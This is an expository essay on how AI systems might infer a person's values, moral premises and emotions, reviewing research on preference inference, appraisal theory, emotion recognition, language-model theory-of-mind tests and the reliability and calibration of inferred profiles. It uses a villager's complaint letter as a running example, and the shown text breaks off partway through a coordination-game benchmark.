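Most of what people care about never shows up in their choices. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he knows nothing about, feels the same. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

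He argues that people value many things as means to something else, so an AI can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes a vaccine would help, she will value being vaccinated. An AI that sees her getting a flu shot can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid the flu. An AI using standard methods for learning what people find rewarding from their behaviour might instead conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated.

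His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here *r(o)* is the outcome's intrinsic value, meaning what it is worth to the person in itself. The other outcomes that it could affect are x₁ to xₙ. The impact on each is the expected value if *o* happens minus the expected value if it does not:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

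The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose catching the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 5% with the vaccine and 20% without it, so the vaccine's impact is (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5. If she hates needles, r might be −0.5, which leaves a total of 1. If she thought she was immune, the impact would be zero and she would skip the shot.

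The same calculation can help distinguish two reasons for wanting a village vote. Suppose stopping the wind farm is worth 10 to the villager, and she thinks there is a 70% chance of stopping it with a vote and a 10% chance without one. As a means of stopping it, a vote is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to her. If she then learns that most of her neighbours want the turbines, and lowers the 70% to 10%, a vote is worth nothing to her as a means. If she still wants one, she presumably values being asked for its own sake or for some other benefit, such as better relations with the council.

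The method cannot derive moral values that serve no further end. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who is asked why he exercises. He will say for his health, and if asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. But if asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Ultimate ends like this belong in r, which the formula takes as given. If the villager thinks that people are owed a say whatever the outcome, an AI cannot calculate that value from her concern for her view or her house.

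An AI might still reach it another way. The belief that this council should have asked this village may be one case of a general belief that people should have a say in what affects them. If she has also objected to a school closing without consultation, she is more likely to hold the general belief. But a vote is a way of having a say, not a cause of having one. De Font-Reaulx's formula deals with causes and effects, so it would need an addition to cover principles and their instances.

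The formula also handles duties poorly. Some people would refuse to break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. If kept promises were just good outcomes, breaking one to save two would be the better choice. The formula can match the refusal by assigning an enormous intrinsic value to keeping one's *own* promises, but we would first have to discover the duty some other way.

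The essay is a philosophical proposal and does not test a working system. It seems most useful for ruling out explanations. If a demand makes sense as a means to something the person already wants, an AI should hesitate before claiming to have found a deep moral principle behind it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when a value rests on a false belief, as when a smoker thinks smoking is harmless.

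### Does she want it, or is she making a mistake?

All these calculations assume that people mostly choose what they want. The temperature allows for random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting things off or overestimating how much control they have. If the villager never went to the council's information evening, she may not care about being consulted, or she may care and have put off registering until it was too late.

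Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They split a person into what she wants and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases. They then suppose that an AI knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation. Even so, any set of wants fits her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. For example:

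- She wants exactly what she does, and pursues it perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and would act this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and fails perfectly.

More observation cannot rule out any of the three, because they all predict the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that they are among the simplest, since each adds only a line or two to a description of what she does. They argue that a realistic account is more complex, because it must also include how strong each of her biases is and how that strength varies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. They have not proved that realistic accounts are more complex, and they label it a conjecture.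 But they do prove that reversing both the wants and the planner in any realistic account gives another that is about as simple as the original.

In Stanley and colleagues' model, for example, reversing the sign of every weight turns the altruist into someone spiteful who hates money. If the temperature also changes from 1 to −1, the minus signs cancel and every probability stays the same. The researchers avoid this by allowing only positive temperatures, which means assuming that people tend to choose what they value. That assumption is surely right, but the participants' choices could not have shown it.

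Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points *normative assumptions* and compare their result with Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". They illustrate the result with a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger. Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could see her reasoning. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would then be relying on normative assumptions that we use all the time without noticing.

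Even when two theories of someone's preferences make identical predictions, the choice between them matters a great deal once an AI acts on them, because the AI could help her get what she wants or the opposite. In physics, as the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes, it makes no difference which of two theories with identical predictions we use to predict.

Still, the proof is about an AI that assumes nothing, and people assume a lot when they interpret each other. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we often agree about who is being irrational, so we must share some assumptions, and they hope that a small set of these would be enough for an AI. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that the villager who writes against the wind farm doesn't secretly want it. But we share fewer assumptions that could settle harder questions, such as whether she missed the information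 evening through indifference or procrastination. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument.

Asking her helps, but the proof still applies, because her answer is also behaviour. We have to assume that people usually mean what they say. The table of probabilities for the fairness remark shows how much depends on that assumption.

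According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), we could work out someone's preferences from her behaviour if we knew how she was irrational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, suggest that this view can be either too optimistic or not optimistic enough. They simulated people with various biases and tested how well a program could recover what each one wanted. In one of their examples, a driver who plans ahead merges in the same way whether she likes to drive fast or slowly, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference, even to an observer who knows that she is rational. A short-sighted driver does reveal her preference, because she mistakenly starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't.

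A program with the right model of someone's bias can learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. But a program that treated a systematic bias as random noise sometimes did worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the program got its strength wrong. An AI that has no data on the habits of the villager who missed the information evening might do better to ignore her absence.

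In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built mistakes into inverse planning. Their model assumes that people look only a few steps ahead, sometimes do things they did not intend, and sometimes muddle their goals, for example by spelling "pear" as "paer". In one test, people watched a character walk through a maze to collect one of three gems. The character wasted a key on the first door to the red gem and could then never reach it. The human observers saw at once that it wanted the red gem, and the model inferred the same. An older model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach, because it allows only for random errors like those in Stanley and colleagues' choice rule. Across 16 such videos, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's.

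This shows that a program can use some of our assumptions about mistakes, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. But the researchers had to write those assumptions in, and they gave both the people and the program a list of possible goals, which a reader of a villager's letter wouldn't have.

### Using a language model to fill in the numbers

In the worked example, somebody had to think of the three motives and decide that the remark had a probability of 0.6 or 0.2. Large language models can now do both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe a system that uses a language model for the guesses and Bayes' rule to combine them. Given a story and a question about a character, it works like this:

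1. The language model lists what happened, what the character did and what the character said, in order.
2. It proposes which hidden states matter for the question, such as the character's goal or belief.
3. For each hidden state it suggests a few possibilities, and the system drops the implausible ones.
4. The language model estimates the separate probabilities, such as how likely someone with this goal and belief would be to act this way. The system combines them using Bayes' rule.
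5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another hidden state or looks further back in the story.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. Unknown to her, a monkey then nibbles them, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The system has to judge whether she thinks the roses are fresh. It first considers the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes, which gives a probability of 0.50 and so favours neither answer. It then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so Kavya probably thinks they are fresh.

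Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 81% correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses, when asked directly. The gap was largest on a set with long descriptions of people's movements around a home, where AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o 44%. When the researchers chose the hidden states by hand, the score rose only to 83%, so AutoToM was choosing them well. A current model may gain less from the extra structure than GPT-4o did.

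For the villager's letter, such a system might suggest that she wants a say, a fair share of the burden or a stable house price. It would then estimate how likely each motive would be to make her write "Nobody here was asked." An official could check these estimates. If one of them assumed that people worried about house prices almost never complain about consultation, the official could reject that estimate and run the calculation again. This is harder to do when a chatbot only states her motive.

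The language model's estimates are visible, but Zhang and colleagues report that they can be inaccurate when several possibilities are similar, such as "she wants a say" and "she wants a fair share". The system also sometimes leaves out a hidden state that matters. It decides whether to add hidden states by how certain they make the answer, with a small penalty for complexity. That is reasonable for a story with one correct answer, but the correct conclusion from a two-sentence letter may be that several motives remain likely, and a system that favours certainty could miss that.

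The test stories also leave out the number that mattered most in the worked example, which is how often people would appeal to fairness when their real motive was something else. Kavya has no reason to make excuses for using the roses, but a person defending her position in public may have several, and a language model has to guess that number for people like her.

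## What a person's emotions reveal about their moral assumptions

Suppose the villager adds a third sentence to her letter: "I am furious." We may learn something about her from this, though nothing new about the wind farm. People are upset when a storm flattens their fence, but they are usually furious only if they think somebody is to blame. Her fury is therefore some evidence that she thinks somebody has treated the village badly. That belief is closer to a moral assumption than a dislike of turbines would be.

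### From evaluation to emotion

According to *appraisal theory*, an emotion arises from an *appraisal*, a person's evaluation of an event against her goals and expectations. Psychologists proposed the theory to explain why one event can produce different emotions in different people. When the council approves the wind farm, the farmer who owns the field is relieved and the villager is angry.

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, list some typical questions behind an appraisal, such as whether the person got what she wanted, who caused the event and with what intention, whether she could influence it, and how likely it was. The psychologist Ira Roseman's version of the theory treats an emotion as a combination of answers to questions like these. Brännström and Nieves (2026) turned his version into a formal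 model in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*. Roughly, if the villager holds the council accountable and thinks she can still do something about it, she will be angry. If she blames nobody and can do nothing, she is more likely to be sad.

Saxe and Houlihan (2017) point out in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind* that people also compare events with their moral values. An emotion can therefore be evidence of a moral view. They describe an experiment about a character named Grace, who adds a white powder to a girl's coffee. The powder is poison, and the girl dies. When Grace smiled, participants inferred that she had known about the poison and had wanted the girl to die. The participants worked backwards from her emotion to her beliefs and goals, much as inverse planning works backwards from a choice.

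*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of appraisal theory in which observers first infer a person's separate appraisals and then decide which emotion they add up to. An AI looking for a moral premise can probably learn more from the appraisals, such as "she thinks the council is to blame and could have acted differently", than from the label "angry".

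### What anger, guilt and fear suggest

The villager's emotions might point to quite different things:

| Emotion | Typical appraisal | What it might suggest about her |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Someone has wronged us and could have acted differently | She thinks the council owed the village a say, or a fairer share of the burden |
| Guilt | I have failed in a duty | She thinks the village ought to help produce clean energy |
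| Fear | Something I care about is under threat | She expects to lose money, quiet or her view |
| Sadness | We are losing something for good | She thinks nothing could replace the landscape |

Guilt is especially informative because it can reveal a principle that counts against the person's own argument. A villager who feels guilty about opposing the wind farm may believe that everyone should do their part for the climate. She might leave that belief out of a letter to the council because it would weaken her case.

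A person's fear reveals less about her moral assumptions. It suggests that she has an interest at stake, such as the price of her house, but not that she thinks anybody owes her protection. She can fear a fall in house prices and still accept that the council has the right to cause one.

Anger usually has a target, which helps to narrow down the premise. If she is angry with the council, her complaint is probably about how it made the decision. If she is angry with the next village for refusing its turbines, she may care more about each village taking its fair share. But knowing the target isn't enough to identify the rule she thinks someone broke. She could be equally furious with the council because it failed to consult residents, built without their consent, or broke a promise to hold a vote. Asking what would calm her down might help. An apology might be enough if she thinks the council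 was rude, but not if she thinks its decision has no authority without a vote.

### When a feeling misleads

A person's emotions can come from something unrelated to the issue they are discussing. In the shock experiment that Haidt cites, people put up with stronger shocks because they blamed a pill for their racing hearts. The villager may still have been angry from an argument with her son when she opened the planning notice, and taken it out on the council.

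Her anger may also rest on a factual mistake. Perhaps the council did write to her, but at her old address. When she finds out, her anger will probably fade, although she may believe just as firmly that councils must consult people. An AI that used her anger to judge how strongly she held that belief would wrongly conclude that her moral view had changed.

An emotion is harder to interpret when it conflicts with what the person believes on reflection. A man from a strict religious family may feel guilty about working on a Sunday, years after he stopped thinking it was wrong. If an AI inferred from his guilt that he thinks Sunday work is wrong, it would attribute to him a rule he has rejected. But the AI can't always side with the considered view either. Someone who argues that the village should accept the turbines, and gets angry whenever she walks past the site, may be responding to an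 unfairness that her argument doesn't account for. It seems best to point out the conflict between her anger and her argument, and let her decide which to revise.

Finally, people can hold a moral principle without feeling much. A retired planner who has sat through 20 public consultations may firmly believe in them but sound bored when writing about this one. Some people write "I am furious" when they are only mildly annoyed, because they think furious letters get answered.

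### Predicting emotions on a game show

Houlihan and colleagues built the most detailed model of how people infer someone's emotions from her choices. They used *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two players talk, then each secretly chooses to "split" or "steal" a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Splitting never earns a player more money than stealing, so the game is a form of the *prisoner's dilemma*. Contestants nevertheless split about half the time.

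The model predicts a player's emotions in three steps:

1. **It infers what the player wants and expects.** This step is inverse planning. A player may want money, may dislike ending up with less than the other player, and may dislike ending up with more. She may also care what the audience concludes about her on each of these points, since she is choosing on television. The model works out which combination of these six motives, together with a belief about the other player, would make her choice likely.
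2. **It computes her appraisals of the result.** It compares what she got with what she wanted and with what she expected. It also works out how she would have fared if the other player had chosen differently, and if she had.
3. **It turns the appraisals into emotions.** For this, the researchers asked 554 people how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, such as envy, relief and guilt, after various results. The model learned from their answers which appraisals go with which emotions.

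Suppose a player chooses to split a pot of $100,000, thinking there is a 70% chance that her opponent will split too. If we consider only money and ignore the model's adjustment for very large sums, she expects 0.7 × $50,000 = $35,000. Her opponent steals, leaving her with nothing, $35,000 less than she expected and $50,000 less than if he had split. If she had stolen too, she would still have had nothing, but he would not have won the pot. People expect a player in her position to feel envy and contempt. They would expect more guilt if she had also stolen, although she would have won the same amount.

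To test the model, the researchers showed 1,512 other people a photo and a short description of particular players, such as a software engineer at Google or a city council member about to run for state senate. These observers predicted each player's emotions. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the model. One did not use the player's choice to infer her motives, and the other assumed that players care only about money. In the scores below, 1 means that the model's ratings were identical to the observers':

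| Version | Match with observers' predictions | Match on how a player would differ from a typical player |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The middle column makes the task look easier than it is. People expect winners to be happier than losers, so even the money-only version did fairly well. It did badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also got joy wrong, because observers expected a player who split the pot and took half to be about as happy as one who stole all of it.

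The last column matters more for our purposes, since an AI reading the villager's letter needs to know how *she* feels, not how a typical villager would. Here both reduced versions were almost useless, so it seems that people adjust their predictions to the individual by thinking about her motives, including her social ones. But the full model scored only 0.439, even though it used other observers' ratings of each player's motives. This was partly because the observers disagreed with each other about how to adjust. They also had little more than a face and a job title to go on, so many of their adjustments were probably stereotypes. For example, they expected the engineer to be more envious than the council member if his opponent cheated him, because they thought he cared more about not being taken advantage of.

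### What the model doesn't tell us

Houlihan and colleagues did not ask the players how they felt. They state that they modelled the emotions observers expect, and did not test whether the observers were right. A score of 0.854 therefore means that the model captures our everyday theory of emotions well, but that theory could be wrong in places.

Saxe and Houlihan note that people tend to assume that others share their desires, values and norms, and that they underestimate how well others recover from bad events. The first error is a serious problem for interpreting moral assumptions. If an AI learned from observers who value consultation, it might expect a villager to be angry about not being asked because the observers would be. It would then attribute the observers' moral assumption to the villager.

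Some evidence suggests that appraisals predict real feelings. In an earlier study that both papers cite, a program received people's ratings of about 6,000 real-life events on 25 appraisal questions. It picked the emotion the person had reported, out of 14, for 51% of the events, which is far better than guessing, and observers judged only 10% of its choices to be wrong. But people had answered the appraisal questions for it, whereas an AI would have to work out the answers from a letter.

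The model also doesn't represent what people owe each other. It includes what a player expected to happen, but not what she thought *should* happen, and the two can differ. If the villager has watched the council ignore residents for years, she may not be surprised that it ignored them again, but she may still be furious. If a player promises to split and then steals, the model can represent the other player's disappointment and her dislike of being left behind, but it has no separate term for the broken promise. To infer moral assumptions from emotions, we would need to add such terms, and the difficulty would be deciding which ones.

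### Reading a face and reading a letter

Many companies sell software that they say detects emotions from faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence that a scowl means anger, a smile means happiness, and so on for six common emotions. They argue that inferring anger from a scowl, for example, is justified only if four conditions are met: angry people regularly scowl, people who aren't angry seldom do, both patterns hold in other situations and cultures, and researchers have good grounds for thinking that the people they count as angry really are.

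It is easy to overlook the second test. Say that 10% of the people at a village meeting are angry, that angry people scowl 40% of the time, and that everyone else scowls 10% of the time because they are concentrating or can't hear. If someone scowls, the chance that he is angry is:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31

In this example, angry people scowl four times as often as others, but most scowls come from people who are not angry.

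Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not regularly enough for others to infer anger from a scowl, and that people scowl for many other reasons. They found that researchers almost never address the fourth test. People also hide their feelings from an early age. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschool children received a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something like broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them.

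How we read a person's emotion often depends more on context than on their face. *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams that takes on a new meaning once we learn that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors who posed for detailed scenarios used even moderately consistent facial expressions for only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise). Observers often read the emotion in a photo differently when they also saw the scenario.

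Faces can still be informative. In a commentary summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, other psychologists reply that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match emotions one to one, and suggest studying them together with voice and body movements. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, think the field has relied too much on asking people to label faces with words, and should also measure what people do in response to them.

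The objection is weaker for text than for facial expressions, because a writer can name her emotion and explain what it is about. "I am furious that nobody asked us" supplies much of the context that a photo leaves out. But the four tests still apply. Many angry people write politely, while others call a decision "a disgrace" out of habit, and what counts as a strong complaint in one culture may be ordinary bluntness in another.

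With text, we can at least ask the author what they felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions authors reported feeling with the labels that other people and language models gave their texts. Both the people and the models had significant difficulty identifying the authors' emotions, though the models did better in nearly every comparison. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the author, and telling the models about the author's background helped slightly.

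This is a problem for most research on emotions in text, which uses outsiders' labels as the correct answers. Barrett and colleagues recommend calling a match with such labels "agreement" rather than "accuracy". Writers' own reports can also be wrong about what moved them, but the villager probably knows better than a stranger whether she is angry.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Language models do very well on written tests about emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models scored 81% on average, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

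| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotion someone is most likely to feel | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a longer story describes | 85% | 67% |
| What someone in a difficult situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| How to think about a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to respond to an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

The researchers ran these tests in December 2024 and January 2025, so current models may well score higher. The models had probably seen some of the questions, since several of the tests are online. But they also did well on the test about setbacks, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 could also write new questions. Across five studies with 467 people, its tests were as hard as the originals on average, although individual tests were sometimes much easier or harder. Raters found that 88% of its scenarios were not very similar to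 any of the originals. So the models have learned something general about emotions.

Language models have learned how emotions typically work. One test question concerns Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor leaves the company. The options for how he feels are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The intended answer is presumably relief, because something bad has ended. The test's correct answers come from appraisal theory, so a high score shows that a model can apply the theory to a tidy example. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* reports that the score of an older model, GPT-3.5, on the same test depended on the prompt. One prompt included an instruction to appraise the situation before answering.

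But a real Alfonso might feel regret, because he had hoped to win the supervisor's respect. The villager's letter is more like his case than like the test question. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous, and that we need more research on whether models can use what they learn about a person during a conversation. All the tests came from Australia or Switzerland, so the preferred answers may not suit other cultures.

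The tests also mostly describe a situation and ask for the emotion or the best response, whereas an AI reading the letter has to start from the emotion and work out what the person thinks someone owed her. Some of the answers also depend on moral assumptions. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. You can comfort him and risk being late, cancel the meeting, or tell him you will find time another day. The test scores the answers using a theory of conflict management, but how much you owe a crying colleague is partly a moral question. A model that picks the approved answer has matched one view of what you owe him, which he may not share.

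### Five readers and fifty texts

If emotions are evidence of values, knowing which emotion a reader sees in a text might help predict which values she sees in it. *Taking a SEAT* tested this with 50 explanations from the Dutch energy consultation that Liscio and colleagues studied. Five computer science students labelled each text for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT), and for the values it expressed.

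The students barely agreed on values or emotion. On a version of kappa for more than two labellers, they scored 0.51 for topic and 0.17 for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), but only 0.014 for values and 0.004 for emotion, about what we would expect from random labelling. The task may explain some of this, because the students chose from long lists of labels and were told to follow their own perspective, and a sentence about who should run an energy project may not express much emotion. But the low agreement still suggests that one reader's emotion label for a text like this is a poor guide to what another reader would see.

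The researchers then asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict which values each student would find in each text. In some versions, the prompt included the student's own SEAT labels for that text and for similar ones. These are the average F1 scores when the model saw labels for ten texts in total:

| Labels from the student | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.217 |
| Topic | 0.219 |
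| Sentiment | 0.230 |
| Argument | 0.240 |
| Emotion | 0.248 |
| All four | 0.351 |

Emotion labels alone made little difference, and the researchers don't count any single label as an improvement. Using all four labels together improved every student's predictions. This fits with appraisal theory, since we learn little from "angry" until we know what the anger is about, which the topic and the argument supply. The study didn't test emotion paired with just the topic or just the argument, so it can't confirm this explanation.

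Even the best average is low, and with only five students, one unusual student can change it a lot. The best individual score, 0.444, was for the student who knew most about value theory, perhaps because that student labelled more consistently. Giving the model 15 labelled texts instead of ten lowered the average to 0.327. A larger model might make better use of the labels. The method would also be awkward in practice, because the reader has to label a letter for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic before the model can predict which values that reader will see in it.

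The model predicted the students' interpretations of texts that none of them had written, so the study doesn't show whether such labels help identify an author's own values.

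## How reliable a model of one person has to be

Suppose an AI reads the villager's letter and writes a short profile of her. According to the profile, she assumes that councils must consult people, values fairness, and is worried about the price of her house. Before using the profile, an official should ask whether the AI would write the same one tomorrow and whether it is true of her. If the AI gives the profile a 90% confidence rating, he should also ask how often profiles with that rating are right.

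### Reliability, validity and calibration

*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same material. *Validity* is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. *Calibration* is whether stated confidence matches accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Reliability is the easiest of these to achieve. A program that answers "house prices, 95% sure" for every letter gives the same result on every run. If 40% of the writers are mainly worried about house prices, it is right 40% of the time and badly calibrated. Changing "95%" to "40%" would fix the calibration, but the program would still give the same answer for every writer.

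*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures. Its ratings hardly changed over ten repetitions and correlated strongly with ratings by ordinary people (0.76 to 0.87), especially for the most famous figures. But most people know celebrities only through the media. The model had probably learned these figures' reputations, which may be quite unlike their personalities.

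A system can also be well calibrated in general and overconfident about a particular person. Suppose an AI reports 80% confidence about every letter, and is right about 90% of the long letters and 60% of the short ones. If two-thirds of the letters are long, it is right 80% of the time overall. But the villager wrote only two sentences, and the AI is right about only 60% of letters like hers.

We can't check a system's calibration on one person alone, because it makes too few separate guesses about that person. Even if a system were right to be 80% confident in each guess, it would get six or fewer out of ten right about one time in eight.

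### What averaging can fix

Researchers often measure reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the things scored rather than from noise between runs.

Suppose an AI scores letters for anger from 0 to 100. The scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 points, so their variance is 10² = 100. If 60 of that comes from consistent differences between letters and 40 from noise, the reliability of a single score is 60/100 = 0.6. The noise has a standard deviation of √40 ≈ 6.3 points, or 0.63 of the scores' standard deviation. A letter that scores 70 on one run could easily score 62 on the next.

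Averaging several runs divides the variance of the noise by the number of runs:

| Runs averaged | Variance from noise | Reliability | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 10 | 60/70 ≈ 0.86 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 4 | 60/64 ≈ 0.94 | 2.0 points |

Averaging does not remove an error that every run shares. If the AI mistakes bluntness for anger and scores every blunt letter 15 points too high, the average of ten runs will also be 15 points too high. The bias may even raise the reliability, because it adds a consistent difference between blunt letters and polite ones.

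Reliability also depends on how much the letters differ. If all the writers are furious, the consistent differences between letters might have a variance of only 10. With the same noise, the reliability of a single score would fall to 10/50 = 0.2. The reliability measured on varied letters can therefore be far too high an estimate for similar letters, or for small changes in one person's mood.

### 213 measures of a phone call

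Krzemińska and colleagues tested how well such scores repeat. They divided 15 call-centre conversations into 552 segments averaging less than six seconds. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every segment four times. The 213 measures ranged from word counts to shifts in emotion.

Only 31 of the 213 had a single-run reliability of at least 0.9 in all three models. When the researchers instead considered the average of the four runs, 89 met that standard. These are some of the single-run figures:

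| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| How positive or negative the emotion is | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| The call-centre worker's empathy | 0.366 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Change in how positive the emotion is | 0.052 | −0.032 | 0.254 |

A figure near zero means the scores are almost all noise. The models' scores were fairly consistent for how positive an emotion was, but not for how much it had changed. This is probably because a change is the difference between two scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share but keeps the noise of both. Most of the 31 measures that passed were counts or lengths, which an ordinary program could compute without a language model.

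The models also differed from each other. Only 9 of the 31 measures, and 19 of the 89, had nearly identical values in all three models. When two models consistently give different scores to the same segment, at least one must be wrong, even if both are reliable.

The standard was strict, since a measure failed if even one model was inconsistent. A company that used only Gemini 2.5 Flash would have had 126 measures to choose from. Longer passages might give steadier scores than six seconds of speech, and newer models may do better. But the study did not test validity, because the researchers think human judges are not a stable enough standard for such measures. Some of the 31 measures that passed could therefore be repeatable but wrong.

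An official could run a similar check on the villager's letter by asking an AI ten times what she is assuming. If it names consent six times and fair shares four times, he shouldn't rely on any one answer. If it names consent every time, its answers are consistent, but he still doesn't know whether she would agree with them.

### Three guesses at 80%

The villager's profile contains three guesses, about her premise, her value and her motive. If each is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about half the time:

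0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

If each part of a three-part profile is 80% likely to be right, and errors in the parts are independent, the whole profile has about a 51% chance of being right. Adding an equally accurate guess about the person's emotion would lower that to 41%. For the three-part profile to be completely right 80% of the time, each part would have to be right about 93% of the time.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. An AI that misunderstands what she meant by "asked" will probably get both her premise and her value wrong. The whole profile would be right 80% of the time if the errors always fell on the same letters, but only 40% of the time if no two errors fell on the same letter. An official who sees "80%" next to every line could easily assume that the whole profile is 80% likely to be right, which is true only in the best case.

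He can reduce the problem by making only the guesses he needs. To answer the villager's argument, he needs to know her premise but not her motive, and guessing her motive can only add errors.

### Keeping track of who knows what

An AI also has to distinguish what the villager knows from what it has been told. If it has read in the council's records that the council wrote to her at her old address, it must still recognise that her complaint is sincere.

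The classic test of this ability is a question about a short story. Alice puts a ball in a box while Bob watches. Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. Where will Bob look for it? The right answer is the box, because he didn't see the ball move. Many language models can now answer such questions, so researchers have developed harder tests.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models read 895 short stories and list what each character believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.62. It answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly, so a model can answer questions well without reliably identifying who believes what. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was away. In a separate task,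 GPT-5 labelled beliefs that the researchers supplied. It was right 83% of the time overall, but only 67% of the time about whether a piece of information was private, shared or public.

The 0.62 is a rough figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the lists that counted as correct, and those lists had an F1 of only 0.73 against lists written by people. GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched. When Llama 3.3 did the matching instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points out of 100, although the models' ranking barely changed.

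Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the stories with a game that models are unlikely to have seen in training. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must choose the same word from a list without communicating. In one round, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

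| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It fits both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | scalpel | The surgeon has only her own job to go on, and the tailor can foresee this |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

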